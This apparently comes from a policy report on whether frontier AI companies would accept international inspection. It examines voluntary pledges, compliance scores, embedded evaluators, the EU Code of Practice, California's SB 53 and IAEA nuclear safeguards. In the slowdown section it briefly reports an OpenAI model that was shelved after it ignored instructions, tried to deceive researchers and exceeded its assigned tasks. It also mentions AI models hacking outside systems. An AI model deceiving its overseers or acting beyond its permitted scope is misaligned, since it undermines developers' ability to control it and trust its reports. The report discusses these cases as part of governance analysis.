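Several absences together could be stronger evidence that a company is hostile than one alone. Five absences with the same odds would lower the estimate to about 36 per cent if each were independent evidence of the company's attitude. But if the company stayed away from all five because its government did, the second absence would add very little to the first, and the fifth almost nothing. Only one absence has been confirmed so far.

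The values of a and r are close for attending a meeting because a company gets much the same benefits whatever it thinks of inspectors. It meets heads of government, hears early what they are planning and appears responsible. Bengio acknowledged in New York that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, though he thought independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. A company that opposes inspection may have more reason to attend, because it can argue against the idea before governments settle on it. Meanwhile, a company that already works closely with national testing institutes might see no need to send anyone to an ethics forum.

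Sending a senior delegate is only slightly better evidence that a company would accept inspection than sending a junior one. Chief executives have little time to spare, so sending one suggests that the company takes the meeting seriously, but its aim may be to win the argument. Appearing by video is a weaker signal because it takes less time. Amodei and Delangue could address the Security Council without travelling to New York, and neither had to hand over a model or a log file to be heard.

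What a company says at a meeting can be more informative than its attendance. Amodei publicly asked for systems that would let states verify commitments, so it will be awkward for Anthropic to oppose such a system if governments design one. Altman said that developers should supply strong evidence of safety, and governments can quote this to him when they think OpenAI's evidence is weak. The companies could still object to a particular inspector, or to what the inspector wants to see, but they would have more to explain than if they had not attended.

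This evidence is of little help in judging DeepSeek, which has no confirmed attendance at any of the eight meetings. Its absence from Bangkok is as ambiguous as OpenAI's, but OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike DeepSeek, have published proposals and made speeches that give some idea of what they would accept. If DeepSeek had spoken at the Security Council, governments could at least have compared a Chinese frontier company's position with Beijing's.

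## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

A company's pledge is better evidence than its attendance at a meeting, because outsiders can later check whether the company kept it. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan for an international agency, companies would begin by voluntarily adopting some of the agency's likely requirements. Companies have since made enough promises to test whether this voluntary stage leads to binding oversight.

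### What the companies promised

The White House collected the first large set of promises in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more, including Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight commitments. For example, the companies agreed to have outsiders help search their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to report publicly on what their models could do. They also agreed to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

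The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three years later, the US federal government had no such regulations for frontier models, and the White House was again collecting voluntary commitments.

| Pledge | Main promises | Large AI developers that signed | Developers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023–24 | Test models, share information, protect weights, report publicly | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft | DeepSeek, xAI |
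| UNESCO letter, Kranj, February 2024 | Guarantee human rights in making, buying, selling and using AI | Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Hold back a model if its risks cannot be sufficiently reduced | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu | DeepSeek |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | Study how people use AI; test models in more languages | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek not named |
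| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft, DeepSeek |

UNESCO's letter has the weakest list of AI developers. Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) names the signatories as Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, GSMA, INNIT and Telefónica. Microsoft was the only American signatory building AI at frontier scale. Several of the others mainly buy AI or build it into their products, which fits the letter's coverage of buying and selling AI as well as developing it.

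Eight companies signed an agreement at UNESCO's second forum on AI ethics, in Kranj, Slovenia. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which were absent from the next forum, in Bangkok, did not sign at Kranj either. UNESCO's press release, *AI Ethics*, states that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their full part in guaranteeing human rights. But UNESCO cannot compel them, and its director general could only call on other companies to follow their example.

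Companies would have to give up much more to keep the Seoul promise. According to the UK government, which secured it with South Korea, 16 companies agreed in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. They included Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. The companies accepted a limit in principle, but each was to set its own by publishing a safety framework that identified the risks it would consider intolerable.

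The Delhi commitments are much less demanding, and no company there promised to hold back a model. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* describes two: to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on matters such as jobs, and to evaluate models in more languages and local settings. Testing in Hindi could well uncover faults that testing in English misses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI were among the signatories, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), which adds that safety was not a core theme of the summit.

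Pledges became less demanding between Seoul and Delhi, which suggests they are not steps towards inspection. But the change may have more to do with the hosts than with the companies. Brookings saw the Delhi summit as part of a wider shift from safety towards spreading AI and using it for development, which mattered more to India than to Britain.

The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is just President Trump's preferred name for AI. Besides audits and board oversight, the companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The promise about hacking was a response to that summer's break-ins.

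People close to the accord immediately disagreed about where it would lead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and seemed to consider the work finished. The one-page text mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

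### Scores for keeping the White House promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the most systematic check of any of these pledges. They used the wording of the eight White House commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what each indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team of four settled the rest.

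The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta scored 67 per cent and Nvidia 50. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13. The frontier companies, whose cooperation an agency would need most, did best.

It is less clear that the pledge made them do better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those in the second group to sign. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit with the first group's existing practices.

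The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent in the summary and 22.9 per cent in the results. The lower figure must be right, because no company met all three indicators, so the five that scored any points could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available, or 21 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two indicators. If Google and Amazon met one each, the total is 8 of 48, or 17 per cent.

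Companies also scored badly on sharing information with the government, a promise that matters a great deal for an agency. Of the 16 companies that made it, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) test their models directly.

A broader rating reached similar results a year later. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight companies in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. The institute's views may well have made its reviewers strict, but they would not easily explain the gap between the leaders and the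 rest, which Wang and colleagues also found.

### What public documents leave out

Both ratings rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so they can be too high or too low. Only one of the eight White House commitments requires public reporting. A company could have excellent security and score zero because it published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing every detail of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them.

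A company can also earn points without doing much. The average score for watermarking (marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them) was 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no models that produce images or sound and so had nothing to mark. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety charities, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

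The more serious gap is information about what happens inside a company. On the day of the 2026 accord, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. OpenAI had the highest score for keeping its White House promises. The two findings are compatible, because the scoring covered an earlier period and none of its indicators measured whether managers listened to their own staff. Someone could have found that out with access to employees and internal messages, but not from OpenAI's website.

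A high score is therefore modest evidence that a company does what it promised, and somewhat better evidence that it is used to explaining itself, a habit that would help an inspector. The scores reveal almost nothing about how a company would respond if an inspector asked for something it wanted to keep secret.

### Whether companies let governments test their models

Giving others access to a model is a harder test than publication because the company gives up some control over what they discover. Leading developers promised access at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* refers to four major developers that agreed to testing before deployment.

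By late April 2024, three of those four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments. The government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

The record has improved since then. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tested GPT-5.5 before its launch. It and its American counterpart look mainly for dangerous abilities, in areas such as hacking and biology, and for ways around a model's protections. But neither can require a company to provide a model, so a company that disliked an institute's findings could refuse the next request or hand over a model so late that the testers had only a few days.

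In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British politicians later publicly accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments set no publication deadline that could have settled the dispute.

Anthropic offered much closer access in September 2026, when it committed, without waiting for others, to the continuous outside evaluation that Amodei had proposed. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Amodei was listing embedded evaluators among the steps Anthropic had already taken (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

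This is the best evidence so far that a pledge can lead to something like inspection. An evaluator working in the office could notice warnings that the company ignored, which no public document would reveal. But Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it wants, whereas a government inspector has a legal right to stay even if the company objects. Amodei seems to recognise this difference, since he also wants a law requiring embedded evaluators.

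### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies can also change a promise before it becomes burdensome. Each company controls the safety framework it promised at Seoul, so it can amend the rules it is supposed to follow.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is understandable, because OpenAI's caution may achieve little if a competitor has already created the same danger. But the strictness of OpenAI's commitment now depends partly on the safeguards of its least careful competitor.

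Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its leaders argued that it made little sense for one company to pause while its competitors continued.

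The two companies gave essentially the same explanation, which others in the industry have also given. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition in July 2026 saying that no single company could slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure". If that is true, companies are least likely to keep a voluntary promise when a dangerous model would also be very profitable, which is when an agency would most want them to keep it.

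### The promise to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic have set a poor precedent for slowing down voluntarily. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 each company published a paper calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI, then released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public within the same fortnight.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's essay of 12 September within nine hours. The essay called on them to "pace the frontier". One of them, Hassabis, added that the details still needed work. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

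Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, but that "progress will still seem fast". He did not specify a pace that outsiders could measure. He also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led Chinese ones, because otherwise the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

On 22 September, ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, treats the releases as part of a price war. Both companies said they were passing on savings from more efficient models. Anthropic acknowledged that this was its first release since Amodei's appeal. It said that Opus 5.5 had undergone the company's most rigorous alignment testing to date (tests of whether a model acts as its developers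 intend), that outside groups had evaluated the model, and that it had safeguards previously reserved for a more advanced model.

These explanations are reasonable up to a point. Nolan agrees that none of the three was a frontier model, because they made existing abilities cheaper without adding much to them. Amodei had asked companies to slow the growth of capabilities, so a cheaper model does not break his promise. But it strengthens the original motive for racing, since each company was competing for the other's customers. Anthropic released another inexpensive model, Sonnet 5.5, six days later.

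On that same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems team, said the company had an extremely high standard for anything it delivered to users, according to the Chinese financial news report *一起呼吁“AI减速”？* (中财网, 2026).

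A company that cancels a nearly finished product gives up real money, although how much depends on how soon it releases a repaired version. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Customers are unlikely to want an agent that deceives its owner, and after the summer's break-ins another incident could have been disastrous. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model it considers faulty, but weaker evidence that it would hold back one that works well and worries only outsiders.

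On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay would run from November to January, that it was mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Amodei added that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a lead that size.

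Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to prevent a rapid cycle in which each model is immediately used to build its successor. According to InfoQ, a technology news site, Amodei wants a law to set this period at 60 to 90 days at first, which is roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's own.

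Sceptics can reply that a slowdown hurts the leader least. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. The objection has some force against a general appeal for rules, but less against the delay, which bound only Anthropic and gave its rivals six weeks to catch up.

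Anthropic made its stricter promise, to pause, when nothing obliged it to stop, and withdrew it when competition intensified. Nine months later, it delayed a model for its own reasons. Its policies alone would have been a poor guide to its conduct in either year.

### Where promises became duties

Governments in Europe and California have turned some of the same promises into law. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the EU's Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, sets out a way to fulfil them. Under the code, providers of the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on each model's risks, and notify it of serious incidents. These commitments resemble the Seoul promises, except that companies now report to a public authority.

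A company may decline to sign the code, but it must still obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek did not sign either.

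A company that refuses to sign the code mainly loses convenience. Meta has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and it can expect more questions from the Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to fine companies that break the Act. Most frontier companies evidently thought the more predictable route was worth taking. Meta refused to sign a code that a regulator could use to judge its compliance, although it had earlier signed the Seoul commitments, which nobody could enforce. This is a clear case of a pledge that did not lead a company to accept oversight, though Meta is still subject to the Act.

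California took a more direct approach with SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help outsiders learn of warnings that managers ignore.

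SB 53 lets companies decide much of what they promise, but makes it illegal to break those promises. OpenAI or Anthropic may still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whereas in September 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion, according to Basu. If delaying a model would cost a company $100 million, a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. The law probably influences companies more because a published breach would embarrass them and give evidence to courts, customers and other regulators.

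Companies do not always resist legislation. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, and Amodei's November essay asks for federal legislation on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on self-improvement. He thinks federal law should set a minimum and states should mostly be free to go further. A company that has already accepted a burden has good reason to want its competitors to accept it too.

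### What makes a pledge hold

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business, and publicly verifiable, for instance through a report six months after signing. The slowdown pledges show why precision matters. Nobody can establish whether a company has "paced the frontier", but a breach of a six-week delay or a 14-day wait can be tied to a particular date.

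Precise commitments help only if someone can check whether companies keep them. The public learned about OpenAI's cancelled model from OpenAI and the press, and about the neglected safety warnings from journalists. Embedded evaluators would be a more regular source of information, provided that they could publish their findings and the company could not dismiss them for doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI could write both conditions into a contract without waiting for any government.

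Companies are also more likely to keep a pledge when their rivals are bound by it too. They have kept promises that demanded little of them, and occasionally ones that demanded a lot, without rivals being bound, but OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their policies with competitors in mind. A joint promise would help only if each company could check that the others were keeping it. The five or six companies that would need to make one include Meta, which has already refused to sign the European code, and DeepSeek, which has signed none of the pledges compared here.

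Enforcement has so far come from governments. The Seoul frameworks became duties when the EU and California gave them legal force. The companies' earlier promises made this easier because regulators could require something the industry had already called reasonable. An international agency could also use voluntary commitments as a first draft of its rules. It would still need member governments to give those rules legal force, as California did, and to set larger penalties than California's, which might change a company's decision about a release.

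Anthropic's delay will be a small test in January of whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. The embedded evaluators should be able to tell whether the company waited until its security improved or only until the six weeks ended.

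## How nuclear safeguards reach private operators

IAEA inspectors enter plants that belong to private companies, although no company is a member of the agency or signs an agreement with it. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* lists the ability to audit private as well as public installations among the agency's strengths. This access weakens Nabil's objection that the IAEA is a poor model for an industry of private firms. In the nuclear case, states took on duties first and then imposed them on companies, whereas AI companies first made promises, some of which European and Californian lawmakers later turned into duties.

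### From the treaty to the plant

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, reaches a reactor or fuel factory in five steps:

1. Every member without nuclear weapons undertakes, in Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.
2. The state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model text, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required*, covers activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere", so it makes no difference who owns the plant.
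3. The state writes the duties into national law and gives a regulator the job of applying them.
4. The regulator makes compliance a condition of the operator's licence.
5. The operator measures its nuclear material, keeps records and reports to its government, which reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit the plant and check the records against the material.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a safeguards agreement as one between the agency and a state or group of states, sometimes joined by a regional authority such as Euratom, the European nuclear community. The operator does not sign anything with the agency.

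Under the American rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, a private company has a say in the details of its safeguards but no veto. When the IAEA selects a plant, the US government and the agency negotiate a "facility attachment", which sets out what the plant must measure and report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses private plants, must give the company a reasonable chance to help draft the attachment and to comment before the government agrees to it. The NRC then amends the company's licence to match, and can do so by order if the company objects.

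The government also acts as an intermediary when inspectors visit a company. The IAEA notifies the State Department, the NRC notifies the company, and an NRC employee accompanies the inspectors throughout. The company must turn away anyone whose credentials the NRC has not confirmed. It must let inspectors with confirmed credentials examine records, check instruments, take duplicate samples and install their own measuring equipment. A company that breaks these rules risks court orders, fines and the loss of its licence, and wilful violations are a crime.

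All of those penalties are American. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA cannot punish a breach itself. Its staff report to its board, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, and the Council can impose sanctions.

An agency that depends on states can lose access to a whole country at once. IAEA (2025) reports that it stopped verification in Iran when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Later that year, the *U.S. Statement* (2025) accused Iran of refusing access and of withholding required reports on its uranium for more than five months. An AI agency that worked the same way could lose access to a company as soon as the company's government stopped cooperating, even if the company was willing to continue.

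Inspectors can also miss what a state does not declare. Annual inspections of Iraq's declared plants almost entirely missed an extensive secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War (Congressional Research Service, 2017). In 1997 the agency's members adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Signing one is voluntary, and 148 countries had done so by 2017.

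### A worked material balance

At a plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid, nobody can simply count the pieces. The operator instead closes a material balance, much as a shop compares its stock with its receipts. Suppose a plutonium fuel plant starts the period with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. Its books show that 105 kg should remain, but its staff measure 104.8 kg:

100 + 40 − 35 − 104.8 = 0.2 kg

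The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", so the missing 0.2 kg is one fortieth of the amount its inspectors aim to detect.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the 8 kg figure is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. It is not the minimum needed for a bomb or the amount in a typical one. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its members' expense. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* adds that the agency's advisers proposed its numbers in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not as requirements.

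Whether a gap of 0.2 kg is suspicious depends on how accurately the plant can measure its material. The IAEA expects an error (one standard deviation) of about 0.5 per cent when a plutonium fuel plant closes its material balance. For the 140 kg this plant had to account for, that is roughly 0.7 kg. Statisticians usually become suspicious at two or three standard deviations, here 1.4 or 2.1 kg, so a gap of 0.2 kg is unremarkable. At a reactor, inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies, so there should be no gap, and any that appears needs an explanation.

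The method is much weaker at a large plant. The expected error for plutonium reprocessing, which recovers plutonium from used fuel, is 1 per cent. A plant that handled 8,000 kg a year and closed its balance only once a year would have an error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Monthly balances would reduce the error for each period to about 7 kg. The agency therefore encourages frequent accounting at such plants and adds cameras and seals. It also totals the differences over time, because a thief who took 0.2 kg in each of forty periods would have 8 kg.

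### American plants, open by choice

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-armed states it recognises to accept safeguards. The United States offered to accept them anyway, mainly because of a commercial dispute. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, describes the dispute. In 1967 Japan and the European countries without nuclear weapons complained that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem.

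That December, President Lyndon Johnson replied that the IAEA could apply its safeguards to all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The Bureau considers the two offers instrumental in persuading the main industrial countries to accept the treaty. The American offer opened the country's own companies to foreign inspectors to reassure their competitors.

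The offer became an agreement in 1980, and it leaves the US government with a good deal of control. The government decides which plants are eligible and can remove any that become associated with national security. The IAEA chooses which eligible plants to inspect, but it must take account of the government's duty to treat similar American firms alike. The IAEA never intended to inspect every eligible plant, because fully inspecting all those in the US and Britain would have doubled its safeguards budget. Australia proposed that it concentrate on plants with advanced designs or those most sensitive in international competition.

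According to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, close to 300 American sites were eligible for inspection in 2020, but the IAEA had inspected only about 20 since 1980. Twelve of those were NRC-licensed plants according to the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, or thirteen, including six commercial power reactors, according to another NRC source. By 2020 the IAEA was inspecting only one American site, a government plutonium store in South Carolina. Four private plants, including Westinghouse's fuel factory and Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico, only submitted accounts of their nuclear material.

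Inspections of private plants were once more common. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* (White-Horton and Lane) reports 209 inspections between 1981 and 1990 at 14 sites, most of them power stations and fuel factories. Since 1994 the great majority of inspections have been at government sites, although the IAEA visited Urenco's plant in 2014 and 2015.

The American case is good evidence that a superpower can make private owners admit international inspectors, but much weaker evidence that it would let those inspectors look wherever they wanted. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion about the five nuclear-armed states covered only "selected facilities" and allowed for material that the states had withdrawn under their agreements.

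A similar offer for AI would let Washington list the data centres that inspectors could enter, and take off the list any that took on military work. This exception would probably cover a larger share of AI than of nuclear power, because civil reactors and weapons plants are usually separate places, while one data centre can run the same model for a bank and an army.

### Managed access and AI secrets

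The Additional Protocol lets a state ask for "managed access", which limits a visit to protect commercial secrets, safety or information useful for making weapons. The limits must not prevent inspectors from credibly establishing that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A plant might cover a machine, switch off screens or keep inspectors to an agreed route. If it blocks one way of checking for undeclared material or activities, it has to make a reasonable effort to offer another.

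An American company can also ask the NRC not to send a sensitive document to the IAEA. If the NRC agrees, inspectors read it at a location in the United States. The company can propose a separate accounting area around a secret step in its process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without watching what happens inside.

Inspectors can learn a lot about a uranium enrichment plant without learning the design of its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. That design is commercially valuable and useful to anyone who wants a bomb. Under arrangements for commercial centrifuge plants, inspectors may enter the centrifuge hall at short notice to look around, measure radiation, check seals and take samples. The samples can reveal whether the plant has enriched uranium beyond the level it declared, but not how to build the centrifuges.

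An AI agency would need similar ways to get the answers it needs without seeing a company's secrets. The table lists possible methods for the three things a frontier company is most likely to protect.

| Secret | What the inspector needs to know | How the inspector could find out | What might still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model can do, and whether the company released the version that inspectors tested | Test it on the company's own computers and compare digital fingerprints | Little, if no copy leaves the building |
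| Training methods | How much computing power the company used and whether it followed its safety rules | Check chip logs and electricity use, and interview staff | Possibly the method itself |
| Training data | Whether it includes dangerous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen | Run agreed searches on site and take away only the results | Some clues about the company's sources |

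Weights look like the easiest of the three to protect. An inspector could identify a model by its digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the model's file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can rebuild the file from the code. The inspector could record the fingerprint during the tests and check it again after release, but would still need a way to confirm that the company calculated the second fingerprint from the model its customers were using.

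Training methods are much harder to protect, because a valuable one may be simple enough for an inspector to remember, whereas a centrifuge can't be carried out of an enrichment plant. The inspectors best able to judge a training method are also likely to have worked for a competitor, or to do so later. The IAEA's rules help a little by letting a state refuse a particular inspector and requiring the agency to protect the commercial secrets it learns. An AI agency could also ban inspectors from working for a frontier company for several years after an inspection, though that would make it harder to hire good ones.

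Companies could therefore reasonably accept tests of their finished models and still resist questions about how they trained them. Fears for trade secrets can defeat an inspection scheme. Wasil and colleagues note that such fears among drug companies led the United States to reject one proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators who would see far more than managed access normally allows, but the companies agreed to this for evaluators they choose themselves. An international inspectorate would include citizens of rival countries, and under the nuclear rules the government, rather than the company, would request limits on what the inspectors saw.

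### Why the industry accepted oversight

American companies entered the nuclear industry on the government's terms. The government had built the first reactors and enrichment plants for the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under licence, but until 1964 the government kept ownership of the enriched uranium that fuelled them. A company that refused oversight therefore could not own a reactor or get fuel for one.

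The NPT gave other countries a similar incentive. It forbids members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. A Japanese utility that wanted American fuel therefore needed its government to accept inspections. The industry also got fairly considerate terms. The IAEA's model agreement requires inspectors to avoid "undue interference" with plants and to respect prudent management. In the United States, the agency reimburses companies for extraordinary expenses it has agreed to in advance.

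Companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a reactor disaster might cause, and manufacturers were reluctant to build without more protection. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has renewed repeatedly, most recently in 2024. The operator of each large reactor now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount.

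The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 apply a similar bargain in many other countries. The operator is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, and must have insurance or other funds to cover that liability. In return, national law can cap the operator's liability, victims generally have to sue in the country where the accident happened, and suppliers are largely protected from claims. This protection matters a great deal to suppliers. American reactor makers held back from building in India for years after a 2010 law there let operators recover some damages from suppliers.

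These laws cover accidents, not the diversion of material to weapons, so they did not directly secure the industry's consent to IAEA inspectors. They made nuclear power a business worth entering, and companies needed a licence to enter it. A government could offer AI companies a similar limit on liability in return for inspections. Companies would find the offer attractive only if they expected courts to award very large damages against them. The limit could also make them less careful, and victims of a disaster whose damages exceeded it might not receive full compensation unless the government paid the rest.

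### What gives peer review its force

Accidents gave nuclear companies a reason to watch each other. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 nearly bankrupted the plant's owner and damaged confidence in every other operator. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant for about two weeks roughly every two years to watch the staff at work and grade the plant.

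The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant or fine its owner. It relies partly on embarrassing chief executives, who learn at a private meeting how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The Price-Anderson Act adds to the pressure because every operator could have to pay for another's accident.

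Unlike INPO, the NRC can shut a plant down, and at least one case suggests that INPO needs a regulator with that power. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left.

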